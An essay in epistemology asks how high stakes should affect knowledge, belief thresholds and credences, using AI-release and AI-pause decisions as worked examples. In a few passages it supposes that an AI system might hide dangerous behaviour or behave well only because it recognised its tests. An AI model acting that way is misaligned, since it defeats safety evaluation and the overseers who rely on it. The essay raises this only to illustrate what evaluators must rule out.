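A campaigner has a credence of 0.95 that advanced AI will kill everyone if anybody builds it. He has to choose between supporting a permanent ban, which no later government could lift, and a pause that governments could lift or extend. If he is right, the ban is only slightly better, say by 1 unit, because governments could keep extending the pause. If he is wrong, the ban is worse by 200 units, because it gives up for good whatever safe AI would have offered. The threshold for relying on his prediction is therefore 200 / 201, or about 0.995. His credence is below that, so he may not rely on the prediction when choosing between the two. At his credence, the ban's expected value is about 9 units lower than the pause's.

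This result depends on the pause being nearly as protective as the ban. If the campaigner expects governments to lose patience and let the pause lapse, the ban gains more in the case where he is right. Once that gain exceeds about 10.5 units, a credence of 0.95 is enough. If the only alternative to the ban were to carry on building, the ban might gain 10,000 units, and a credence of about 0.02 would be enough.

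The engineer does not know that her system is safe, but it doesn't follow that she knows it is dangerous. Russell notes that the stakes ratio for a claim is the inverse of the ratio for its negation, so the threshold for the claim that the system is dangerous is 1 / 10,001, or about 0.0001. The engineer's credence of 0.001 is above that threshold. This means only that she should hold the system back if her only other choice is a full release, just as she should if she were certain that it was dangerous. Passing the threshold is at most one condition for knowledge, and she can't know something that she is 99.9% confident is false.

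Neither the engineer nor the campaigner needs knowledge to act. The engineer can hold the system back because there is one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe, and the campaigner can support the pause because he thinks doom is likely. Hawthorne and Stanley allow for this when they say that a driver may turn left because the restaurant is probably on the left. The engineer might be right to release the system on the probabilities alone if the potential gain were larger, and the campaigner might be right to demand the ban if he had less faith in pauses.

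### Whose stakes count?

The loss of 10,000 in the engineer's case is a loss to the whole world, and her own death would be a tiny part of it. If the only stakes that could affect what people know were the ones they care about, a colleague who cares only about his bonus might know from the same test results that the system is safe, while the engineer does not. In *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides*, Grimm quotes a similar objection from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore. They object that if it is easier to know things you don't care about, someone who wants to know whether penguins eat fish could stop studying penguins and have a drink in the hope of ceasing to care.

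The stakes of whoever is judging the person's knowledge don't seem to be all that matters either, since people also tend to deny that Hannah knows the bank will be open when only she has something to lose. Grimm adds a version in which neither Hannah nor those judging her have much to lose, but their colleague Allan will be evicted if he can't deposit his pay cheque. Grimm expects most people to say that Hannah doesn't know in this case either. The simplest view that fits all these judgements is that the highest stakes count, whether they belong to the believer, the person judging the belief, or certain third parties. On this view, the bonus-minded colleague loses his advantage, because other people's lives count even if he doesn't care about them.

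Grimm supports this with Edward Craig's account of what the concept of knowledge is for. Craig supposes that people first needed a way to mark good sources of information, such as someone who can tell which mushrooms are fit to eat. At first a source was good enough if it met the needs of the person asking. But information gets passed on, so people came to want sources that were also good enough for those who would hear it later. The engineer's case fits this account well, because if she tells her manager that the system is safe, her word may reach a regulator and then a hospital, neither of which will see the test results. Grimm also thinks that it ordinarily takes more to know that a space shuttle's safety features work than to know something about which mistakes usually do little harm.

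If the standard for knowledge rises with the stakes, it could rise without limit, because we can always imagine somebody whose life depends on the 323rd number in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas. If that person's stakes counted, hardly anyone would know a telephone number, and Grimm warns that "Scepticism looms." He would count only the people who "might actually" come to rely on the belief, and ignore those who "merely might", in the sense that we can imagine them doing so. He compares this to a host who has left a bowl of peanuts on the coffee table. The host should think about moving it if a friend with a severe allergy may visit tomorrow, but not just because such a visitor is conceivable.

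AI is a harder case for this answer than the telephone directory. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% even if progress is slow, so one can't dismiss the danger as imaginary. If everyone's survival is at risk, perhaps nobody knows anything that bears on AI.

That would follow only if every mistake about such a claim risked catastrophe, and few do. Gardiner's *Relevance and Risk* describes someone who bases a trivial decision on whether a tidal wave will hit a distant town. The wave would be a disaster, but little depends on whether this person is right about it, so they don't need especially good evidence. Most people are in this position with AI. Someone who books a camping trip on the assumption that there will be no AI catastrophe this year won't cause one by being wrong.

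Even for people inside AI companies, the formula should use the expected loss. Suppose a technician has a credence of 0.999 that the record of a safety test is complete, and not rechecking it saves her an hour, worth 0.01 units. If the record is incomplete, there is one chance in 10,000 that the missing part would have prevented a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 units. The expected loss is then 1 unit and the threshold is about 0.99, so she can rely on the record. If the chance were one in 100, the threshold would be about 0.9999 and she would have to check. The sceptical conclusion therefore applies to claims on which a release decision heavily depends, but not to everything relevant to AI. It can also apply to a combination of claims that can each be relied on separately. If a release depends on twenty such records and errors in them are independent, a credence of 0.999 in each gives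 a credence of only about 0.98 that all twenty are complete.

### Saving for a pension

The examples so far suggest that a person can rely on a claim for one decision and not for another. Suppose Marta has a credence of 0.98 that the world in thirty years will be normal enough for a pension to be worth having. Saving gains her 10 units if she is right, and loses her the 5 she could have spent on holidays if she is wrong. Her credence is above the threshold of one third, so she can sensibly pay into the pension. She also advises a minister on a safety rule for AI companies, and if she takes a normal future for granted, she will advise against the rule. That gains 1 unit if she is right, but has an expected loss of 1,000 if she is wrong. The threshold for this decision is about 0.999, which is above her credence, so she should not take a normal future for granted when she advises the minister.

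This seems a sensible way to live, and people who worry about AI don't have to cash in their pensions to follow it. But it leaves open whether Marta knows that the future will be normal. On Weatherson's view, beliefs depend on the questions one is currently interested in, so she might know it at lunchtime, while filling in the pension form, and no longer know it at two o'clock, when she is back at work on the safety rule. She would be in much the same position as Sam on Schroeder's Ferris wheel.

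Fantl and McGrath have reason to resist this. They think people who can properly rely on a claim can often be content that it is true and relieved that they needn't check further. Marta can't feel relieved about the next thirty years just because filling in a pension form requires so little confidence. So even at lunchtime she probably doesn't know that the future will be normal, and is simply making a good bet. Defenders of encroachment can easily accept this, because she can save exactly as much based on a probability. Many purists would also hesitate to say that anyone knows what the world will be like in thirty years. Ordinary claims about next week are a harder case, because people do say they know those, and some AI decisions depend on them.

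### When the harm falls on other people

A few people at an AI company would decide whether to release a system, but nearly all the victims of a bad release would be outsiders. Philosophers discussed this kind of case long before AI. Grimm mentions W. K. Clifford's shipowner, who has what looks like good evidence that his ship is seaworthy, but not good enough when other people's lives depend on it. Moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect knowledge and justified belief, follows quickly from ordinary pragmatic encroachment. If you know a claim only when you can properly act on it, and the risk to other people affects whether you can properly act on it, then that risk can affect whether you know it.

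According to Fritz's *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, the main challenge for defenders of this view is to explain why the moral considerations they appeal to are unlike bribes. Suppose a donor promises to pay for a malaria programme if the engineer comes to believe that her system is safe. The offer gives her a moral reason to want that belief, but it doesn't help her know that the system is safe.

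Armendt's distinction helps here, because it separates stakes that depend on whether a belief is true from stakes that depend on whether someone holds it. According to Gardiner, the philosopher Sarah Moss similarly holds that only the harm a belief would do if it were false can make it harder to justify. The donor would pay whether or not the system was safe, but the deaths would happen only if the engineer were wrong.

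Much of the recent writing on moral encroachment is about prejudice. Basu argues that the evidence needed for a justified belief can shift with the moral stakes, and that someone with a racist belief has failed to attend to the risk of wronging others by what they believe. Gardiner retells an often-discussed case in which the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Almost all the attendants were Black and few of the members were. Defenders of moral encroachment say that she wronged Franklin by believing he was staff, apart from what she did next. This seems hard to apply to AI safety. A belief that a system is safe isn't about anyone in particular, and if it wrongs people, it does so by leading someone to expose them to danger.

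The moral version can still change the engineer's threshold. Suppose 0.6 of the 1 unit she expects from a safe release is company profit. Someone might leave that out because they think profit can't justify exposing strangers to a risk of death. That reduces the gain to 0.4 and raises the threshold from 0.9999 to 0.99996, so the chance of catastrophe has to be below about one in 25,000 instead of one in 10,000. But moral stakes can also count against caution. The campaigner's ban would affect people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have needed a treatment that safe AI would have found. He can't leave them out of his 200 just because his motives are good.

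### Which mistakes does the engineer have to rule out?

Gardiner rejects moral encroachment and offers a different account of risk, which judges evidence by the alternatives it rules out rather than by how probable it makes a claim. For example, an experienced birdwatcher in the Appalachians sees a hawk and believes it is red-shouldered. He can see several white bands on its tail, so he can rule out a broad-winged hawk, which has only one. He can't rule out a lifelike robot, but he doesn't need to, because that is too far-fetched. A beginner who has never learned to count the bands doesn't know which hawk it is, because she can't rule out an ordinary alternative.

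When a mistake would do more harm, people have to rule out less likely possibilities before they act. If Hannah would lose nothing by going to the bank on Saturday and finding it closed, she can rely on her memory of seeing customers there on a Saturday. If she faces an $80 fee, she should check the opening hours on the door. If she could be evicted, she should also consider whether the sign is out of date. Similarly, before showing her system to colleagues, the engineer might need to rule out only that it gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Before a public release, she might also have to rule out that it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Even then, she can ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as that all her colleagues are impostors.

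None of this requires stakes to affect knowledge. Gardiner points out that a purist can say high stakes widen the range of alternatives someone must rule out before acting, without changing what they must rule out to know. The engineer might then know that her system is safe and still have more to rule out before releasing it. Gardiner also thinks a purist can explain what was wrong with the woman's belief at the club. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so she had failed to rule out the obvious alternative that he was a member.

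The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose the engineer's 0.999 comes mainly from the record of about a thousand earlier systems, none of which caused a catastrophe. If the record covered more than ten thousand such systems, her credence might pass the 0.9999 threshold. Gardiner would probably still object that she hasn't ruled out the possibility that the new system is dangerous. Someone who believes that a twenty-sided die will land on a number from 1 to 19 is very probably right, but has done nothing to rule out a 20. Similarly, a record of past releases doesn't show whether the next system will be another safe one or the first dangerous one. This is a useful warning, but it is persuasive partly because we suspect that a new system is unlike the old ones, and the engineer should already have allowed for that if she set her credence carefully.

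Gardiner's approach also reflects people's different responsibilities. A grief counsellor can accept that a child died in a trampoline accident, while the police have to consider whether a parent was responsible. The police must also investigate an anonymous tip about a school shooting, even if the tip is false and the suspect would never have done such a thing. Likewise, a customer might take a company's word that a system is safe, but the company's safety team could not. If somebody merely mentions on a podcast that the system might behave differently when it is being tested, the team can ignore that possibility, but it no longer can once it finds one sign of this behaviour.

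The approach lacks an agreed account of which alternatives are remote. Gardiner deliberately leaves this open, and suggests that it might depend on what normally goes wrong, what the evidence points to, or what competent people usually check. Birdwatchers have long experience of mistaking one hawk for another, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people. Competent people, such as Hubinger and LeCun, also disagree about what is worth checking. If the engineer had to rule out everything that could conceivably lead to extinction, no system would pass, because, as Navaie accepts, no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe. To know where to stop, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely a dangerous system would be to pass her tests, so she still has to rely on probabilities.

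## What goes wrong if high stakes raise the probability itself?

Credal pragmatists think that high stakes can make it rational to raise a probability out of caution. For example, someone whose evidence supports a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe might call it 10% to be on the safe side. Evidentialists about credence disagree, because they think a person's credence in a claim should be proportional to how strongly their evidence supports it, and that only new evidence should change it. In *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, Gao argues against evidentialism but describes it as the standard view.

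Weatherson (2005) states in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* that if two people have the same evidence for and against a claim, any degree of belief in it that is justified for one is justified for the other. Suppose a minister and a novelist have the same evidence about AI. The minister may have to order a pause, while the novelist only wants a plausible plot. If the novelist is justified in giving catastrophe a 1% chance, so is the minister.

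Evidentialists about credence can still let stakes affect outright belief. Weatherson did so in that paper, and Quanbeck and Worsnip also let practical considerations shift a threshold for belief, without letting them affect epistemic justification (*A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, 2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a numerical example. If believing a truth has value *R* and believing a falsehood has value −*W*, it is better to believe a claim than to suspend judgement when your credence is above *W* / (*R* + *W*). This threshold has the same form as the reliance threshold. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.65 and differ only in the values they assign. One sets *R* at 2 and *W* at 3, which gives a threshold of 0.6, and should believe the claim. The other sets them at 1 and 2, which gives about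 0.67, and should not.

Evidentialists can also accept that news about the stakes is sometimes evidence. Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, imagines John leaving home without an umbrella and then learning that his sister is out at sea in a small sailing boat. A storm would now be much worse, but if she only sails when she has good evidence of fair weather, John should also think a storm is less likely than he did before. Whether the size of an AI catastrophe could be evidence about its probability is a separate question. Evidentialists object to raising the probability just because the catastrophe would be so bad.

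### Counting the loss twice

Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of an accident that would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs 20. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the precaution costs twice as much as it saves. A safety officer then raises her credence to 10% because the accident would be so terrible. The expected loss now appears to be 100, so the precaution seems worth taking. But the 1,000 already accounted for how terrible the accident would be, so she has counted its severity twice, once in the probability and once in the size of the loss.

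If the accident would cost 5,000 instead, the expected loss is 50 and the precaution is worth buying, even though the credence is still 1%. Schroeder therefore thinks that a high credence that the bank will be open does not become more dangerous for Hannah when the stakes rise. Someone who decides rationally using credences uses them only to weight the possible outcomes, and a larger fine already raises the reliance threshold.

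Counting a loss twice can also direct money to the wrong danger. Suppose the officer can afford to remove only one of two dangers, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 or a 20% chance of losing 100. Removing the first saves 10 on average, and removing the second saves 20. But if she has raised the 1% to 10%, she will think that removing the first saves 100 and choose it instead.

The same credence may also affect decisions unrelated to AI safety. Suppose the minister is considering a flood wall that costs 95 and will save 100 in thirty years, unless an AI catastrophe makes it useless before then. If she gives the catastrophe a 1% chance, the wall is worth 99 and she should build it. If she has raised that to 10% to be more careful about AI, the wall is worth only 90 and she should not build it, which leaves people less protected from floods.

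This argument works only against people who multiply probabilities by losses. Someone who instead acts when a danger feels likely enough may count the loss only once if it makes the danger feel more likely. A credal pragmatist can reasonably point out that most people make most decisions in roughly this way. This defence is weaker for a company or ministry that writes down its calculations.

People who think it would be a mistake not to spend 20 units on preventing a catastrophe may be right, but they can defend that view without changing the probability. Someone who would spend 20 units to remove a 1% chance of the accident could say that the accident's true cost is at least 2,000 units, or that expected value is a bad guide to catastrophes. This makes it easier for others to see what the disagreement is about than if the extra caution were hidden in a forecast.

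### A sure loss

Gao gives an example in which someone whose credences depend on the stakes loses money whatever happens. Hannah's credence in some claim is 0.8 when little is at stake. A ticket that pays $5 if the claim is true is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 to her, and she buys one at that price. She turns down a $2 ticket that pays $5 if the claim is false, because it is worth only $1 to her. Then somebody offers her a ticket that costs $4,000 and pays $5,000 if the claim is true. With so much money involved, her credence drops to 0.6. She has learned nothing new, but the $2 ticket is now worth 0.4 × $5 = $2 to her, so she buys it. She has spent $6 on two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay $5, so she loses $1 whether or not the claim is true.

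Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Hannah's loss is the payout multiplied by the shift in her credence, or $5 × 0.2 = $1. She doesn't have to buy the $4,000 ticket, which is worth only $3,000 to her at her new credence, because the offer alone makes her less confident. A bookmaker who knew her well could therefore cause the shift whenever he liked.

It doesn't help Hannah to remember that she already has a ticket. By the time she considers the second one, she has already spent $4 on the first. If she refuses, she can expect 0.6 × $5 = $3 from the ticket she holds. If she accepts, she pays $2 and is certain to receive $5, which also leaves her with $3. At $1.90 she would do better to accept, judging by her new credence.

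Someone who changes their mind because of evidence can end up with the same two tickets. If Hannah had read a report that counted against the claim, she might sensibly have lowered her credence to 0.6, and she would still have lost a dollar. But a bookmaker who knew no more than she did could not have planned this, because the report might have supported the claim instead. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence, her new credence in the claim should equal her earlier credence in it given that evidence. If she follows this rule, the possible rises and falls in her credence balance out on average before she sees the evidence. But if higher stakes always make her less confident, the bookmaker knows which way her credence will move. Even without a bookmaker, foreseeing this shift would put Hannah in the same awkward position as Sam on Schroeder's Ferris wheel.

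This argument assumes that credences determine the prices people will pay, and that Hannah's loss reveals a fault in her thinking. Gao answers that people's bets are a poor guide to their credences, and that hardly anyone meets a bookmaker this well informed. But the loss may matter less than what it illustrates. Armendt thinks that many objections to betting arguments fail if we treat the bets as a dramatic device. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* suggests that someone who is more confident of A than of "A or B" may be making much the same logical mistake as someone who believes A and disbelieves "A or B". A credal pragmatist can reply that this is a conflict between two opinions held at the same time, whereas Hannah never has credences of 0.8 and 0.6 at once.

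The betting argument also fails against a credence that never shifts. Suppose someone always gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance because so much is always at stake, although the evidence supports 1%. A bookmaker can't exploit her the way he exploits Hannah. This matters because human extinction would be just as bad next week as today, whereas the fine at the bank comes and goes.

### The same odds for any stake

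Frank Ramsey, who helped create the modern theory of credences in the 1920s, tied a person's degree of belief to how far they are prepared to act on it. He thought that a definite degree of belief implies "willingness to bet on a given proposition at the same odds for any stake". If Hannah's credence is 0.8, she should be as ready to risk $4,000 to win $1,000 as to risk $4 to win $1. Most people would hesitate over the larger bet, but Ramsey measured stakes by what a person ultimately values, not by money. Losing $4,000 may be much more than a thousand times as bad for Hannah as losing $4. If so, she can refuse the larger bet without being any less confident.

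Armendt (2018) calls a belief stake-invariant if its strength doesn't depend on what is at stake, and asks whether a stake-sensitive belief would make sense. This would be a single lasting state whose strength varies with the stakes, rather than a belief that someone gives up when the stakes change. Nobody could say how strongly a person held such a belief without saying what that person thought depended on it. *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief* gives the example of a teacher who tells a student which part of Ramsey's paper contains an example about yellow toadstools. A radio quiz then offers the teacher a fabulous holiday for answering the same question, and the teacher starts to wonder. In betting terms, a stake-sensitive belief would have several fair prices, and the stakes would determine which one applies.

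Armendt also uses stake-invariance to answer an objection to betting arguments. These arguments usually assume that two bets held together are worth the sum of their separate values, but the values of many things don't add up this way. A hen and a rooster may be worth more as a pair, and someone who already has a coat will pay less for a sweater. But two bets on the same claim are one larger bet on it. If combining them changed their value, the odds a person would accept would depend on the size of the bet, and no single number would be their degree of belief. So anyone who takes credences to be stake-invariant has already ruled out this sort of interaction.

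The answer is unlikely to persuade a credal pragmatist, who denies that credences are stake-invariant. Armendt admits that he has no conclusive argument for stake-invariance and allows that models without it might be fruitful. One practical reason to prefer stake-invariance is that people pass probabilities on to each other. If credences vary with the stakes and a forecaster tells the minister that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the minister has to find out what the forecaster had at stake before she can use the figure.

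In the 2018 paper, Armendt says he tends to think people's beliefs are sometimes sensitive to stakes, though often not rationally. He suggests one possible exception is a belief about what you will do while you are still deciding. As the minister comes to think that a pause would be better than carrying on, she may reasonably become more confident that she will order one. But that gives her no reason to become more confident that AI will be catastrophic if she doesn't.

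### What a raised probability does to accuracy

A forecaster can avoid betting and still care about being accurate. A common way to measure accuracy is the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared difference between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a 1% chance of catastrophe, these are the scores a forecaster can expect:

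| Credence | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0180 |

If the evidence supports a probability of 1% and a forecaster adopts a credence of 10%, her expected Brier score is 0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0180. In general, if the evidence supports *p* and she adopts *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on her credence. The second is the penalty for departing from the evidence, and it is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Raising 1% to 10% adds 0.09² = 0.0081 to her expected score.

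A scoring rule is strictly proper if, whatever your credences are, you expect them to score better than any others. Horowitz argues in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that if people use only strictly proper rules, differences in what they value do not affect which credence is rational. Suppose two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding errors and has a credence of 0.6. Under any strictly proper rule, both should update by conditionalization, so if both have done so, they must have started with different credences. If instead the evidence supported 0.65 and each adjusted that number to suit their values, Horowitz thinks they would be going beyond the evidence.

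Because missing a catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm, a forecaster might multiply the penalty by 11 whenever a catastrophe happens. If she starts with a credence of 1%, her expected score is then about 0.108 if she stays there and 0.099 if she adopts 10%, which is the best score she can expect. This seems to be what a credal pragmatist needs, but once she really has a credence of 10%, the best credence under the same rule becomes 55%, and from there about 93%. To stop this, she has to keep a record of the original 1%. Horowitz describes a similar problem, raised by Frank Arntzenius and Eric Swanson, in which people who use improper rules have to keep "double books" to learn sensibly from new evidence. If the forecaster keeps two numbers and uses the 1% whenever she learns something, it is hard to see why the 10% should count as her credence.

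Someone who thinks credences matter only because decisions depend on them might not care about accuracy for its own sake. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, starts from that position and scores a credence by how badly decisions based on it can be expected to turn out, averaged over the decisions a person might face. Levinstein uses a theorem from the statistician M. J. Schervish to show that, under some natural assumptions, this also produces a proper scoring rule. The safety officer's choice about the accident that would cost 1,000 shows roughly why. At a credence of 1%, she skips the precaution and can expect to lose 10, while at 10% she buys it and loses 20. Higher stakes can greatly increase the loss from a mistaken credence without making it more accurate.

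Levinstein admits that it is hard to justify strictly proper rules on grounds of accuracy alone, so a defender of stake-sensitive credences might reject them. The obvious alternative is to measure the distance from the truth without squaring it. But if someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball, a person who gives each colour a credence of one third is off by a total of 4/3, whichever ball comes out. A person who gives each colour zero is always off by only 1. Under the same measure, the forecaster would expect to score better by rounding a 1% chance of catastrophe down to zero, so it wouldn't help someone who wants high stakes to raise that probability.

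A better reply is that the calculation in the table starts from the 1%. If the stakes had already made 10% the rational credence, the forecaster should use 10% to work out her expected scores, and she would then expect 0.090 from a credence of 10% and about 0.098 from 1%. So the accuracy argument shows that she can't consistently treat the chance as 1% while adopting a credence of 10%, but it doesn't establish the evidentialist claim that her credence had to be 1% to begin with. A credal pragmatist who gives this reply has to accept that the minister and the novelist can both be fully rational when one gives catastrophe 10% and the other 1% on the same evidence. *Total Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Permissiveness* (2015) notes that disagreements like this would be possible if everything in epistemology depended on people's interests, but argues that such total dependence is untenable.

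### Lowering the probability

These arguments apply equally to people who want the probability to be lower. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance that releasing a system will cause a loss of 5,000 units, and a delay that would remove the danger costs 20. The expected loss from a release is 50, so the company should wait. An executive who can't bear the thought of catastrophe, or who finds the delay too expensive, might lower his estimate to 0.1%. The expected loss then seems to be only 5, and the company goes ahead. If he lowered the estimate because of the expense, he counted the expense twice, since the 20 was already in the calculation.

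He would also lose as much accuracy by lowering 10% to 1% as by raising 1% to 10%. If Hannah's confidence returns when the $4,000 ticket is no longer on offer, a bookmaker can sell her the same two tickets in the opposite order, starting while she is nervous.

The stakes are often high on both sides. The campaigner's permanent ban, for example, might lead to the deaths of patients whom safe AI could have cured. If the size of an extinction is a reason to raise the probability of catastrophe, the number of those deaths would seem to be a reason to lower it. A minister considering the ban would then have to decide how far to raise her credence because of one loss and lower it because of the other. She could instead leave it at 1% and include both losses in the calculation.

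## Is there a good case for letting stakes move probabilities?

Evidentialists describe how an ideal thinker would set credences, but real people have to stop looking for evidence at some point. The most detailed defence of credal pragmatism, Gao's *Credal Pragmatism*, starts from this difference. Gao accepts that the stakes would not affect an ideally rational person's credences, but argues that ordinary people can be rational in another sense, called bounded rationality, which takes account of their limited time, attention and skill at calculating.

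Gao divides practical pressures into two groups. When a mistake would be serious or checking is easy, caution matters more, and credences move towards 0.5. When there is a deadline or more evidence is hard to get, settling on an opinion matters more, and credences move towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. For example, you might be buying sandwiches for a friend and have tried free samples of the salmon ones, which didn't taste of peanuts. With that same evidence, your credence that the sandwich contains no peanuts might be 0.8 if your friend merely dislikes them, 0.7 if she has a serious allergy, and 0.9 if she has no allergy but will be at your door any minute.

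Gao thinks these shifts help people decide when to stop looking for evidence. Nobody can look forever, but someone who stopped at random would end up with opinions too shaky to act on. If your confidence falls when a mistake could kill your friend, you will check for longer, perhaps by reading the ingredients. If it rises when you are in a hurry, you will stop sooner.

Gao also thinks credal pragmatism fits the way people talk. Suppose Sarah believes the sandwiches on the right-hand side of the fridge are almond butter and gives one to a guest, but later gives her allergic nephew tuna instead. It would be odd for her to say that she is exactly as confident as before about the right-hand sandwiches but no longer believes they are almond butter. She would more naturally say that she is less sure now. This is a problem for the view that higher stakes raise only the credence needed for belief.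 It is less of a problem for a purist, who can say that Sarah still believes the sandwiches are almond butter but won't risk her nephew's life on it.

Gao later weighed stake-sensitive credences against credences that follow the evidence alone. Following the evidence alone is slightly more accurate and avoids sure losses like Hannah's, though Gao considers such losses too rare to matter. But it takes far more effort, because people's confidence responds to stakes, hurry, noise and boredom, often without their noticing. To correct for this, they would have to spot each influence and then recalculate from earlier credences that they can rarely put a number on. Gao suspects that people who tried would make more mistakes than people who didn't.

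One of Gao's examples is flight insurance. The chance of dying in a plane crash is about one in 188,364, but a nervous passenger may think it is higher and pay $10 for cover. At the true odds, the policy would have to pay out almost $1.9 million to be worth $10 on average. Gao still finds the purchase reasonable, because the passenger can easily afford $10 and gets peace of mind. That reasoning works for small precautions, but a year-long pause in AI development would cost far more, and it would matter much more whether the probability behind it was right.

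### What a pull towards 0.5 does to AI forecasts

Gao doesn't discuss AI or give a formula, but the peanut example suggests rough proportions. The allergy moves your credence a third of the way from 0.8 to 0.5, and the hurry moves it halfway from 0.8 to 1. If the same proportions applied to credences in an AI catastrophe, these would be the results:

| Credence on the evidence | With high stakes | With urgency |
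|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 1% |
| 95% | 80% | 97.5% |

High stakes would make the optimist nine times as worried and the pessimist less worried than before. So this kind of credal pragmatism can't support the idea that a terrible outcome should always seem more likely. Urgency would have the opposite effects, and many people who worry about AI think that little time is left. Gao doesn't explain how to combine the effects of stakes and urgency. A company racing a competitor also feels urgency, and an approaching launch date might raise its credence that a release is safe from 98% to 99%.

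Gao argues that lower confidence gives people a margin of safety when mistakes would be serious. This works for the sandwich because you are fairly confident of the reassuring claim. But the pessimist is confident of the alarming claim, so precautions look less worthwhile when his credence falls to 80%. Lower confidence could still help if it made him look for more evidence before demanding a permanent ban. But the campaigner with a credence of 0.95 already had a reason to hesitate, because his reliance threshold was 0.995.

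The pull towards 0.5 also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance to each of three catastrophes, of which at most one can happen. The chance that one of them happens is then 6%. If high stakes move each credence a third of the way to 0.5, each becomes 18%, and together they come to 54%. But if she asks only whether any of the three will happen, the same rule moves her 6% to about 21%. She can't coherently give that outcome both 54% and 21%. Gao allows coherence requirements to limit how far credences respond to stakes, but this doesn't settle which question she should start from.

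Gao also describes a version that avoids this problem. People give their evidence less weight when caution matters and more when they are in a hurry, then update by conditionalization as usual. This keeps their credences coherent, but high stakes pull those credences towards where they stood before the evidence, which may be a long way from 0.5. Suppose someone began with a credence of 0.1% that AI would cause a catastrophe, and evidence has since raised it to 2% by multiplying her odds by about 20. If high stakes halve the weight of that evidence, it multiplies her odds by only the square root of 20, or about 4.5, and the high stakes lower her credence from 2% to about 0.45%.

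Gao's case is strongest for people who will never do a calculation. Gao says that lay investors who rely on hunches do well to become more cautious as the sums get larger, while experts use forecasting tools and hardly rely on their own confidence. A parent who asks a chatbot how much medicine to give a child is like the lay investor, and a sudden loss of confidence may make the parent read the label. A minister with analysts is more like the expert. Her analysts have no forecasting tool with a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so they also have to rely on judgement. But they can write down the size of the loss separately, so it doesn't need to affect their probability.

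### Possibilities that people had been ignoring

Roger Clarke, Daniel Greco and Aaron Norby have a different explanation of how stakes could change credences. As Gao describes it, people spread their credence only over the possibilities that matter to their interests at the time. Suppose the engineer is showing her system to colleagues and ignores the possibility that it hid dangerous behaviour during testing. The system is safe in every possibility she is considering, so her credence that it is safe is 1. When she has to decide on a public release, she considers the hidden behaviour again. If her evidence supports a one in 50 chance of it, her credence that the system is safe falls to 0.98.

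Clarke and Greco both hold that believing something outright means giving it a credence of 1. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2022), Clarke points out that this avoids a puzzle about lotteries. If high credence were enough for belief, you would believe that each ticket will lose and also that one will win. If belief requires a credence of 1 and your credences are coherent, your beliefs can't contradict each other in this way. The same goes for the twenty test records on which a release might depend. While a technician ignores the possibility of errors, she can believe that each record is complete and that all twenty are. Once she takes errors seriously, her credences fall below 1 and she no longer believes either claim.

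High stakes can make people consider reassuring possibilities they had ignored, as well as frightening ones. A pessimist might consider 100 equally likely futures and think AI kills everyone in 95 of them, while ignoring futures in which an early accident frightens governments into strict controls. If the stakes lead him to include 25 of these, each as likely as any of the original 100, and everyone survives in all 25, his credence in extinction falls from 0.95 to 95/125, or 0.76.

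This is a better defence than the pull towards 0.5, because the stakes affect only which possibilities people consider, and the evidence still determines how likely each one is. But an evidentialist can accept nearly all of it. She can say that the pessimist's evidence supported 0.76 all along, and that 0.95 was a shortcut he should have given up when the stakes were high. For people who make decisions about advanced AI, the stakes are high nearly all the time, so they have little excuse for ignoring any serious possibility. They also need to check that the possibilities they bring back include ways for things to go well as well as badly, because someone who thinks about extinction all day will probably find the bad ones easier to imagine.

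### When a credence is a range

Someone asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe may feel that no single number is right and that the best answer is "somewhere between 1% and 10%". Armendt, in *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief*, asks whether stakes might affect imprecise credences like this one. Philosophers often represent such a credence as a set of precise credences, and compare the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion.

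In the economist Robert Nau's theory, higher stakes widen a person's range of credences. Armendt illustrates this with tickets that pay out if some claim is true. A person making $20 bets will buy tickets at 50 cents per dollar of payout and sell them at 60 cents. For $100 bets, the same person will pay only 40 cents and wants 75 cents to sell. The range of credences is 0.5 to 0.6 at the lower stakes and 0.4 to 0.75 at the higher ones, although the evidence is the same.

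If credences should behave this way, high stakes make people less decisive without making them more alarmed. Suppose a pause would do 4 units of harm and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.8%. If a minister's credence ranges from 1% to 10%, every member of her imaginary committee supports the pause. Now suppose that both harms double because the decision covers twice as many countries. The pause is still worthwhile above 0.8%, but if the higher stakes widen her range to between 0.2% and 25%, some members oppose it.

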